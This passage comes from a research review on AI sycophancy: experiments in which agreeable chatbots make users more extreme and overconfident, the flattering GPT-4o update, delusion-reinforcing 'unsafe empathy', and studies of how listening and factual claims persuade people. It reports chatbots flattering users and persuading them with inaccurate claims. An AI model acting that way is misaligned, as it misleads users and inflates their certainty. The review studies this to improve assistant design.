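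Political views may be easier to harden. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, people who talked with chatbots instructed to validate them came away with more extreme views, and were more certain of them, than people who used ordinary chatbots or were in a control condition. They also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These higher self-ratings were plainly unsupported, since an agreeable chat about politics is no evidence of anyone's empathy. The effect on self-ratings may not be general, though. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks did not rate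 themselves detectably higher against the average person (d = 0.06).

Ordinary assistants agree with users less insistently than chatbots instructed to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to split money between a savings account and a fund. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

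| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its considerations that favored the person's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings (standard deviations) | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Confidence that the right choice lay on the side they first leaned toward | No detectable change | Rose |

The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but it drew people with opposite leanings closer together. Of the 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push these people apart. A chatbot like this would give a user leaning toward emailing the team roughly five considerations in favor for every three against, and some of those against might be new to the user.

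After the ordinary chat, people became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. In tasks with a correct answer, they also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of their added confidence was justified. The subjective tasks had no correct answers, so there is no way to tell whether the added confidence was justified there.

How far this applies to quarrels is uncertain. A chatbot with information about how a lottery or a tax schedule works can correct a mistake about it, but its only information about Dana is what the user typed. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other tasks, but none of their 30 tasks involved a person who had just been humiliated. In quarrels, chatbots' ordinary level of agreement may also be high enough to matter, since the agreeable model in the *Science* live chat endorsed users' actions about as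 often as leading commercial models did.

### Which move the chatbots made

None of these experiments changed validation and nothing else.

| Experiment | The agreeable chatbot | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Called the user's conduct justified | A reply that called it unjustified |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreed with the user's views and reasoning | Several perspectives, with leftover validating language removed |
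| Rathje and colleagues | Validated the user's political opinion | An ordinary chatbot, or a control condition |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Backed the user's leaning with more arguments | An ordinary chatbot, or no chat |

In each case, the agreeable chatbot took a position on the claim or the conduct. These experiments therefore can't show the effect of saying only "It makes sense that you're upset", which takes no position on whether Dana was wrong. Cheng and colleagues accept part of this. Replying to a letter in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the methods of their *Science* paper, they agree that "disentangling the role of factors such as emotional validation" is critical (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). They point to their test of friendly tone as a step in that direction. The test is useful, but a reply can sound like a close friend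 without saying that a feeling is understandable.

A few other results partly separate support from agreement:

- Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, whereas people's enjoyment of the chatbots came from validation, as PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* also reports.
- Conlon and Schwardmann rated every conversation for supporting arguments, agreement and flattery. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people kept to their leanings, and flattery predicted it least.
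- Sun and Wang (2026), whose work Conlon and Schwardmann summarize, studied attitudes to self-driving cars. Agreement without flattery raised people's trust in the AI, but their attitudes stayed largely the same.

These findings suggest that the claims in a reply matter more than its kindness. The evidence is indirect, because validation, unlike flattery, doesn't have to include praise. Conlon and Schwardmann's ratings are also correlational, and people who argue hard for their leaning may get more supporting arguments from a chatbot. Li and Shih's experiment with angry workers, described earlier, comes closest to testing the validation of feelings, but it didn't measure whether participants still blamed their colleague.

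The missing experiment, which would test soothing without endorsement, would be practical because current models can do one without the other. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) collected about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. Two other models rated each reply for soothing (which included emotional validation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what caused the problem or who was to blame). The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .04. Depending on the kind, soothing appeared in 80% to 93% of replies and endorsement in 19% to 40%.

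A one-line instruction changed how much the model soothed and how much it endorsed. It soothed more when told to answer as either a close friend or a licensed therapist, but it endorsed more as the friend and less as the therapist. A researcher could therefore show people two equally soothing replies about Dana, only one of which blames her, along with a plain reply, and ask before and afterward how sure they are that she was at fault. No published experiment appears to have done this.

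#### Whether users can tell the difference

If users hear validation as agreement, the distinction between them may offer little protection. Chi and colleagues asked ordinary raters to look for endorsement, and a majority of them caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The ordinary raters also saw endorsement in about 14% of the replies where the trained raters had not. Some users may therefore take "anyone would be upset" as a judgment against Dana, even when the reply isn't meant as one. The raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, so a developer who relied on such ratings would have no reason to prefer the one that endorsed less.

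In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, participants read replies, ranging from critical to extravagantly approving, about conflicts at work and in personal relationships. They found replies one level above merely affirmative much more sycophantic than the affirmative ones. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but perceived warmth mostly stopped rising at the higher levels. A developer could apparently leave out the heaviest approval without making an assistant seem colder, except in conversations about personal relationships, where the most extravagant replies again seemed warmer.

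Benchmarks have also confused acknowledgment with agreement. *FIGS* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure from users, scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy. It criticizes an earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, for counting acknowledgment as sycophancy and so penalizing models for warranted warmth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people rated chatbots that seemed to agree uncritically as more empathetic, but not more trustworthy.

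### How agreement could make people surer

Three mechanisms could explain why agreement raises confidence, and each would work differently in the quarrel with Dana.

#### Support from a source that seems neutral

A person who hears "you were right" from an outsider has some reason to become more confident. How much depends on how often that outsider would say the same to someone who was wrong. In terms of odds,

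$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agrees})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a user is 60% sure that Dana was at fault, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the assistant agrees with 90% of users who are right and 51% of users who are wrong. The 51% is the rate at which models sided with blamed writers on the forum. The assistant's agreement should then multiply the user's odds by 0.90/0.51, or about 1.8, and raise their confidence to 73%. A user who mistakenly believes that the assistant sides with only 10% of people who are wrong will multiply the odds by 9 and reach 93%, which is 20 points too high.

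Participants in the *Science* experiments described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, agreement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. However, the researchers didn't assign perceived objectivity, so people who were readier to believe the reply may also have rated it as more objective.

Repeated agreement makes the error grow. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user offers a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI affirms again. In that model, even a perfectly rational user can become overconfident. In the example above, a user who treated a second "you were right" as new evidence would go from 73% to 82%, although both replies were based on the same one-sided story.

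Conlon and Schwardmann propose a more optimistic model, in which users expect assistants to flatter them, so they discount what assistants say. This would explain why the ordinary chatbot in their experiment didn't push people further toward their leanings, while an unusually agreeable one raised their confidence. It also fits their finding that regular users moved further away from their leanings than people who used AI less than weekly. But experience with assistants may not help much in a quarrel, where users seldom find out whether the assistant was right to take their side.

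#### Counterevidence that never comes up

An assistant can also raise a user's confidence by leaving things out, even if everything it says is true. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. If a user complains that a coworker never sent some figures, and the assistant doesn't ask whether they went to spam, the user may not think to check.

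*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines how one-sided feedback shapes beliefs. The psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle in 1960 that illustrates the problem. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears that this fits too. They become surer with each try, but the rule is "numbers going up", and only a set such as 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake. An assistant that supplies more examples that fit the user's guess will make the user more confident but no closer to finding the rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite evidence that using AI may strengthen people's habit of testing sets that fit their guess in Wason's task.

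This mechanism has the best support of the three because it fits both the one-sided facts in the political experiments and the importance of supporting arguments in the decision experiment. It would also work when the assistant's reflections are accurate, since an accurate paraphrase of a one-sided story is still one-sided.

#### One's own view in better words

The third possibility is closest to reflective listening. The user writes an angry, disorganized message, and the assistant paraphrases it as "You took the blame for a delay that began with someone else's late figures." The user may find this short, orderly sentence more convincing than the original message, even though it contains no new facts. People also tend to judge a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A paraphrase could produce this effect with the user's own opinion.

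Hardly any studies have tested whether validation from an AI assistant makes people surer of their own views. One small clue comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that opposing considerations were no more closely linked to people's decisions than supporting ones. Reasons people had already thought of should matter less than new objections, so either repetition has some effect or the supporting arguments were often new too. Experiments on human listeners found that good listening made people clearer about their attitudes but not more convinced of them, which gives some reason to expect a small effect when the listener doesn't take sides.

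### People choose assistants that agree with them

One reply to this is that people want agreement and pick the tools that provide it. Hall and Hart (2026) raise the possibility in their paper's title, which asks whether AI itself is to blame for lax thinking or whether people's taste for validation has shaped it to work that way. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means "It is people who choose agreeable AI." Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their ideas, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

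People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed talking with it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one. Hall and Hart treat the longer answers as a sign of mental effort, which they may be, but people also write more when defending themselves. The experiment didn't measure whether people who felt they had learned more also made better decisions. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's ideas, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of support from that of agreement.

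Other experiments also found a preference for affirming chatbots. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with a default chatbot, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one or an objective one. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.5 points lower than the default for trust and 0.8 lower for respect. They rated the default and the two sycophantic versions similarly for respect, which fits Hall and Hart's finding that ordinary chatbots already resemble affirming ones. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

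Users' preference for agreeable answers also shapes the assistants. Lee recounts that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and those ratings tend to favor agreeable answers. Users' ratings are therefore part of the cause, although the developer decides how much weight to give them.

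The preference has limits. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, including some of the leading ones of September 2026, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations. But the models have shown no clear trend toward more sycophancy since 2024. People seem to want roughly as much agreement as assistants already provide.

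People may also prefer a conversation that doesn't give them what they came for. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In another study by the same team, people said they wanted about as much information from an AI as from someone close to them, but much less emotional support and reassurance about themselves. Someone who wants comfort after a bad meeting can reasonably pick a chatbot that takes their side, but many people in the *Science* experiments thought they were getting an outside opinion, so they had not made that choice.

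Telling people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not reduce its effect on their views. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,800 people who discussed a real dispute with a chatbot that treated their actions as justified. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, some saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and some saw that warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People who knowingly choose an agreeable assistant may therefore still come away surer than they should be.

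The strongest point in favor of the reply is that people also seek agreement from each other. Meng observes in a letter that humans are likely to be sycophantic too, and a user without an assistant might have called a friend who would have blamed Dana at once. The human advice in the *Science* comparison came from strangers and columnists with no stake in the outcome. Cheng and colleagues answer that people often want a disinterested judgment from an AI, but concede that nobody knows how the models would compare with friends. If friends agree just as readily, an assistant that takes a friend's place adds little unwarranted confidence.

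Validation could make people surer still if it also makes them less inclined to ask anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people name someone they would normally go to for advice, then discuss their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). They also expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). Both effects are small, but a user who feels finished with the subject is less likely to ask a colleague who was at the meeting and may know when Dana's figures arrived.

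## Whether being listened to makes people easier to persuade

The assistant that advises against emailing the team is trying to change the user's mind. Reflecting the user's grievance first might make the user more open to that advice and, if so, presumably to bad advice as well. Researchers have tested this mostly in arguments about politics, prejudice and conspiracy theories. In the best test with human persuaders, people thought better of a persuader who had listened to them, but were no more persuaded.

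### The case for listening first

People resist arguments partly because giving in is unpleasant. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes several reasons for this. Someone who changes their mind has to admit they were wrong. Their old view may also be part of how they see themselves, for example as a loyal supporter of a party. People also dislike the thought that others can manipulate them. Criticism makes all of this worse, so attacking someone's opinion can strengthen it.

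A persuader who asks what the other person thinks, and doesn't judge the answer, should provoke less resistance. Kalla and Broockman suggest that people may then feel safe enough to acknowledge points on the other side. They may even come up with those points themselves, which would make the points easier to accept because people's own ideas don't threaten them. Itzchakov and colleagues add that listeners in a disagreement often spend the other person's turn preparing a counterargument, which can make attitudes more extreme. A simpler reason to expect listening to work is that people may be readier to believe someone they like.

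Campaigners have built a method called deep canvassing on these ideas. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door and asks for their view on an issue and what considerations they see on each side. The two then exchange personal stories. In a campaign about unauthorized immigrants, for instance, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. They expressed interest in whatever the voter said and didn't criticize hostile remarks. They waited until after this to correct common misconceptions and explain their own position. These conversations took about ten minutes.

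Kalla and Broockman tested the method in three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the experiment on immigration, some voters had the full conversation, and others had a shorter one with the same arguments and corrections but without the nonjudgmental exchange of stories. A third group had a one-minute chat about something else. Over the following months, the full conversation improved attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, while the shorter one had an effect close to zero (0.02).

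An effect of 0.08 is small and would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. The average share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. But the estimated effect includes people who opened the door and then declined to talk, and it was still detectable three to six months later, which is unusual for a ten-minute conversation.

The experiment can't show that listening caused the change, because the shorter conversation left out both the stories and the listening that went with them. In one version of a second experiment, on attitudes toward transgender people, canvassers showed a video of other people's stories and also exchanged stories with the voter. In another, they showed the video without exchanging stories. Both versions had an effect of 0.08. If listening to the voter's own story mattered much, the first version should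 have worked better. This is weak evidence, though, because canvassers avoided judging voters in both versions.

### Separating the story from the listening

Kalla and Broockman later helped run an experiment that was missing from their earlier work. In *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), trained professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 Americans for about ten minutes about unauthorized immigration. The researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practiced high-quality, nonjudgmental listening. They could therefore compare the effect of the story with and without good listening.

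The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and these effects lasted. Participants thought better of canvassers who had listened well, and they thought more about what they heard, but the story was just as effective when the canvasser had not listened well. The researchers measured attitudes right after the conversation and again five weeks later, so they could have detected a delayed benefit of listening.

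The Varsity (2025), a student newspaper at the University of Toronto, reports that good listening also made participants less defensive. If that summary is right, the result is even harder to reconcile with the theory behind deep canvassing. Listening would have lowered people's defenses, as the theory predicts, but without the persuasion that was supposed to follow.

How small an effect could this experiment have missed? With four equal groups of about 371 people, the standard error of the difference that listening makes to the story's effect is

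$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{371}}\approx 0.10$$

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need it to be about 0.29. They can do better by adjusting for what people thought beforehand. If earlier answers predicted three quarters of the variation in later ones, the figure would fall to about 0.15. Santoro and colleagues describe their experiment as well powered, and it was large for a study of live conversations. But the whole effect of the doorstep campaign was only 0.08, or 0.12 among the voters who actually got into the conversation. The result is good evidence against a large boost from listening, and much weaker evidence against a boost of the size that campaigners usually achieve.

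Another possibility is that listening helped persuasion by making participants warmer toward the canvasser but hurt it by making them less absorbed in the story. Kalla and Broockman argue that stories persuade partly because people become absorbed in them and stop looking for objections. Santoro and colleagues' result would then be specific to stories. Listening might still help a persuader who has a good argument, since people who think harder about a message tend to be more impressed by its strong points and less by its weak ones.

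The result can be reconciled with the experiments by Itzchakov and colleagues, described earlier, in which good listening made students' views slightly less extreme. The listeners in those experiments offered no arguments, and students moved toward the middle from both sides. People can become less extreme as they think an issue through without becoming easier to persuade.

For an assistant, the main uncertainty is what counted as listening. The Varsity describes open-ended questions, avoiding judgment and visible engagement. These behaviors go beyond reflection, and some require the listener to be seen. It would be a little surprising if one sentence of paraphrase in a chat window made an argument more persuasive than ten minutes with a trained listener did, but nobody has compared them.

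### Rapport and evidence in conversations about conspiracy theories

Chatbot experiments allow a different comparison, because researchers can tell a model to leave something out and then check whether it did. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI model could substantially weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The result surprised many researchers, since corrections usually have modest effects on committed believers. One explanation was that the model offered better evidence than most people could. Another was that it was patient and friendly, so believers felt understood and became less defensive.

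Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and why they believed it. A model restated the theory as a single claim, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. They then discussed it with GPT-4 in the first experiment or GPT-5.2 in the second, and rated the claim again.

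In the first experiment, the researchers changed the model's instructions. In different versions, they told it to inform people without trying to persuade them, to persuade as briefly as possible, or to persuade without evidence or reasoning. GPT-4o then rated each of the model's messages for 16 strategies, which the researchers sorted into five groups. One group, rapport, included validating the participant, finding shared values and attending to the feelings behind the belief. The researchers analyzed the ratings of the first message in each conversation. The table gives rapport and factual rebuttal in standard deviations relative to the standard conversation.

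| Version | Factual rebuttal | Rapport | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 10.9 points (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Inform only | −0.17 (could be chance) | −1.42 | 11.6 points (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Brief | −0.35 | −1.12 | 13.8 points (9.6 to 18.1) |
| No evidence | −1.90 | −0.03 (could be chance) | 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3) |

People changed their minds about as much when the model dropped most of its rapport but kept its evidence, while most of the effect disappeared when it kept its rapport and dropped the evidence. The remaining 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate the effect of rapport, because the model still said that the theory was false. In the second experiment, belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who had only discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

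The evidence was often specific. For example, if someone thought the moon landings were staged because the flag seems to move, the model might explain that a horizontal rod held up the flag's top edge. An assistant can show that it understands this suspicion by paraphrasing it, but the fact about the rod gives the user a reason to drop it. Conversations in the version without evidence contained 0.7 specific factual claims on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The model in that version talked more about feelings and told more stories. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

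Belief in conspiracy theories fell even in openly adversarial settings, which is evidence against the idea that defensiveness protects it. Belief fell by 11.9 points when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. In another version, they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief fell by 9.1 points, which isn't reliably different from the drop in the standard version.

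#### How much rapport could still matter

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful contribution from rapport. Each comparison with the standard version had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. For the version that only informed people, the interval runs from 3.7 points less persuasive than the standard version to 4.9 points more. Dropping the rapport could therefore have reduced the effect by about a third without the researchers noticing.

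Costello and colleagues also estimated how each strategy was related to belief change while holding the others constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.85-point fall in belief, and the same increase in citing sources and experts with a further 3.24-point fall. For rapport, the estimate was −0.11, with an interval from −2.19 to 1.86. At the end of that interval most favorable to rapport, the rapport missing from the version that only informed people would have lowered belief by about another 2.6 points.

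These estimates are correlational, because the researchers never varied rapport alone. The model that only informed people was also told not to persuade, and the brief one wrote about half as many words. A model may also write more warmly to people who seem stubborn or upset, which would make rapport look less effective than it is. Since the researchers analyzed ratings of only the first of the model's three messages, the estimates exclude any rapport that developed later.

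The experiment also can't show whether paraphrasing a person's belief makes evidence more persuasive, because every participant saw a paraphrase of their belief before the conversation started. Only about 5% said the paraphrase was inaccurate. The experiment does show that an accurate paraphrase, followed by a sympathetic conversation without evidence, does little to change a belief.

The second experiment tested whether changing a belief requires a conversation. A single message tailored to the participant's belief reduced it by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation. Measured against the unrelated chat, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Back-and-forth may therefore help somewhat, but most of the change doesn't require time to build a relationship.

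Across three experiments with 2,594 people, those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by an extra 2.1 points for each point of general trust on a seven-point scale. Suppose a reflection raised trust by half a point, roughly the difference cognitive empathy made in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues. If the relationship were causal and applied to trust gained during a conversation, the reflection would add about one point to an effect of 11 to 15 points. People whose trust in AI was well below average still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points.

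### What persuades in political conversations

Listening might matter more for political opinions, since many of them depend less on facts than a belief about the moon landings does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies. When its only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could, the simplest of the eight, the model moved people 8.3 points toward its position on a 100-point scale.

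A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive, at 10.6 points. The next-best strategy beat the simple instruction by 1.4 points. Deep canvassing, in which the model was supposed to draw out the person's views before arguing, did significantly worse than the simple instruction, but models told to use it also made fewer factual claims. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Conversations averaged seven turns, so a model that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left to argue. Deep canvassing may therefore have done worse because listening left less time for evidence, rather than because people disliked being listened to.

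A canvasser can also tell a true story from their own life, such as one about an undocumented friend, while a chatbot would have to borrow a story or make one up. The poor result for the chatbot's version of deep canvassing is therefore weak evidence of how well the human version works.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the models could fit in far more information than in 200 words. Listening may also have contributed, since a conversation lets the model respond to what a person says, but adapting to the individual doesn't seem to explain much of the advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, or trained them to use it, persuasion rose by only 0.4 points.

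Costello and colleagues cite a similar result from the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where AI canvassers became much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using factual claims. *Personalized to Persuade* is consistent with this result, since a warm style did not make its assistant more persuasive overall.

### Liking a persuader and believing one

The third step in the suspicion about reflective listening is that feeling heard makes users more confident in the assistant's answers or in their own views. The simplest explanation for greater confidence in the answers is that people think better of a listener who makes them feel heard, and believe those they think well of. Santoro and colleagues found that participants who were listened to thought better of the canvasser but were no more persuaded by the canvasser's story.

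A person can decide that someone is kind and attentive and still judge what they say on its merits. In Su's experiment, trust in a chatbot's care barely predicted whether people would follow its advice. A user who finds the assistant sympathetic about Dana still has to judge whether an email to the whole team would backfire. A better argument might be that the email would make colleagues take sides, while the dated messages could settle the matter in private.

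Reflecting a user's view back before correcting a mistake therefore probably won't make the correction much more persuasive, at least when the user has a firm opinion and the assistant has good evidence.

These results provide almost no evidence about users' confidence in their own views, the other half of the third step. The persuaders were arguing for their own position. When an assistant reflects a user's complaint about Dana and then supports it, the user has nothing to resist, so listening can't work by making the user less defensive.

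### When people can't judge the evidence

The results may also not carry over to questions on which users have no opinion and little knowledge. Someone who has wondered about the flag on the moon can see how a rod would explain it, but someone who asks whether ginseng is safe with a blood thinner usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one. They have to decide whether to trust the assistant, and one of the few clues they have is whether it seems to have understood the question. People in the medication experiment were in this position, and they accepted harmful advice more often after an accurate paraphrase than after a garbled one.

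*Personalized to Persuade* cites earlier work in which warmth made people accept an AI's answers mainly when they were uncertain. That would explain why listening and rapport make so little difference in arguments about immigration or conspiracy theories, where people already have opinions. They might matter more when people are looking for answers.

The contrast is less clear than that, because most people in the conspiracy experiments couldn't check the model's facts on the spot either. For example, they had to trust its figure for the temperature the steel in the World Trade Center had reached. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and people still moved toward the models' positions. People evidently respond to detailed claims that look like evidence, whether or not the claims are true.

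This makes the findings on rapport less comforting. They show that specific claims influence people much more than friendliness does, not that people judge evidence well, and a model can produce specific claims that are false. People may believe a detailed wrong answer without any reflection. A reflection could matter more when the answer gives few specifics, like the one about ginseng in the medication experiment.

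A version of Santoro and colleagues' experiment could test this with an assistant. Researchers would randomize whether a reply opens with an accurate paraphrase and whether it gives detailed reasons, and would include questions that participants can judge for themselves and questions they can't. If a paraphrase influences people because they are uncertain, it should make them more likely to accept the reply mainly on questions they can't judge, and most of all when the reply gives no reasons.

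## Ways to show understanding without raising confidence unduly

An assistant can show in several ways that it has understood the message about Dana. Some give the user less reason than others to become more confident in the advice or in Dana's guilt. Throughout the table, the advice is to talk to Dana alone first.

| Design choice | What the assistant adds to the advice | Tested on what people believe or accept? |
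|---|---|---|
| Reflect and validate freely | "You took the blame in front of your whole team, and that sounds humiliating. Most people would find that upsetting." | Not separately from agreement or other changes |
| Ask about what is unclear | "Had Dana agreed to send the figures two days earlier, or did you just need them by then?" | Only with similar clarifying questions |
| Validate the feeling and say what is unknown | "It makes sense if being blamed in public upset you. I can't tell from your message who caused the delay." | No |
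| Add the other side | "Dana may think her figures arrived on time. Check when she sent them and whether they went to spam." | Yes, with opposing arguments and facts |
| State uncertainty | "I'm fairly sure that emailing everyone would backfire. I'm less sure that talking to Dana will work, because I don't know how you two get on." | Yes, but not next to a reflection |
| Leave the reflection out | Nothing | Yes, in arguments about conspiracy theories |

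### Asking where a misunderstanding is likely

An accurate paraphrase tells users little when a misreading was unlikely, so it makes sense to save paraphrases for ambiguous messages, such as the one about Dana. "Two days late" could mean two days after a date she had agreed to, or two days after the user needed the figures. The dated messages would help much more in the first case. The user knows which it was, and may notice while answering that the case against Dana is weaker than it seemed.

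The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, similarly required models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another one. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask for details first, because a generic card would be of little use. Stating an assumption is often the better choice for an assistant too, since the user can correct it without waiting for the answer.

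Questions can also raise confidence. In the smart-lock experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after the assistant had asked them questions, which is a good reason to ask only when the reply would change the advice.

Inviting correction carries another risk, because models can give in too easily. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which the question "are you sure?" alone made models change an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks. The assistant should therefore ask about what the user meant, which the user knows best. A reply that Dana is obviously to blame clarifies the user's opinion without adding evidence about Dana.

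The wording of a paraphrase can also reinforce a user's belief. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional users, a research assistant commented that GPT-5 had redirected a user but, in the same sentence, reinforced the delusion by using vocabulary similar to the user's. If a user writes that Dana "sabotaged" them, an assistant can refer to "the late figures" and still show that it has read the message.

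### Separating the feeling from the facts

Some models already validate feelings without endorsing the beliefs behind them. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) calls replies "unsafe empathy" if they validate a user's emotions while confirming a delusion or enabling harm. In delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the validating replies from open models were unsafe in this sense, compared with less than 5% for the two proprietary models.

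In the same study, after models had accepted the user's premises in four or more consecutive replies, their average score for safety interventions was 0.239 in delusional conversations and 0.603 in conversations about distress. Accepting a user's account is usually harmless when they describe a bereavement but not when they describe secret messages, even if the sympathy is worded identically.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives an example of validating a mistaken belief. A user doubts that the Earth is round because the horizon looks flat. The model replies that it understands why, since the Earth can appear flat from the ground, and then explains that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. This is validation at Linehan's fourth level, followed by a correction. The assistant can't correct the user about Dana this way because it doesn't know what happened, but it can tell the user that.

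OpenAI did not apply its own advice consistently. It told models discussing mental health with users not to pretend to know what those users were going through. But its sample reply to a user who had cheated on a girlfriend guesses at "uncertainty, guilt, or even fear", none of which the user had mentioned.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a sentence such as "I can't tell who caused the delay" keeps validation from making people more confident. Some users hear validation as agreement, so a sentence like this seems necessary. A general caution probably won't be enough, given how little effect the warning labels had. A specific statement about Dana is more likely to work because it concerns the belief in question, but someone who has just been humiliated may hear it as an accusation of lying.

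### Adding the other side

This choice has the best evidence from studies of people, in the experiments on everyday decisions and conspiracy theories. Listing perspectives may lower confidence less than raising specific objections, since people who received a list in the three-week experiment ended up as certain of their own view as people who received agreement.

Telling the user only true things isn't enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to factual statements reduced spirals into false belief but did not eliminate them, presumably because a chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. An assistant could truthfully tell the user that public blame harms teams and that late figures cause missed deadlines, without ever raising the possibility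 of a spam folder.

The assistant has to be careful about what it adds on Dana's behalf. "She's probably under pressure too" is a guess about someone it has never heard from. A fact the user can check, such as the time on Dana's email, is more useful and fairer to both of them. If there is nothing to check, the assistant can raise a possibility without asserting it. OpenAI's 2025 sample reply to a user who wants to stop talking to all their friends does this by saying that "sometimes friends don't get it right away".

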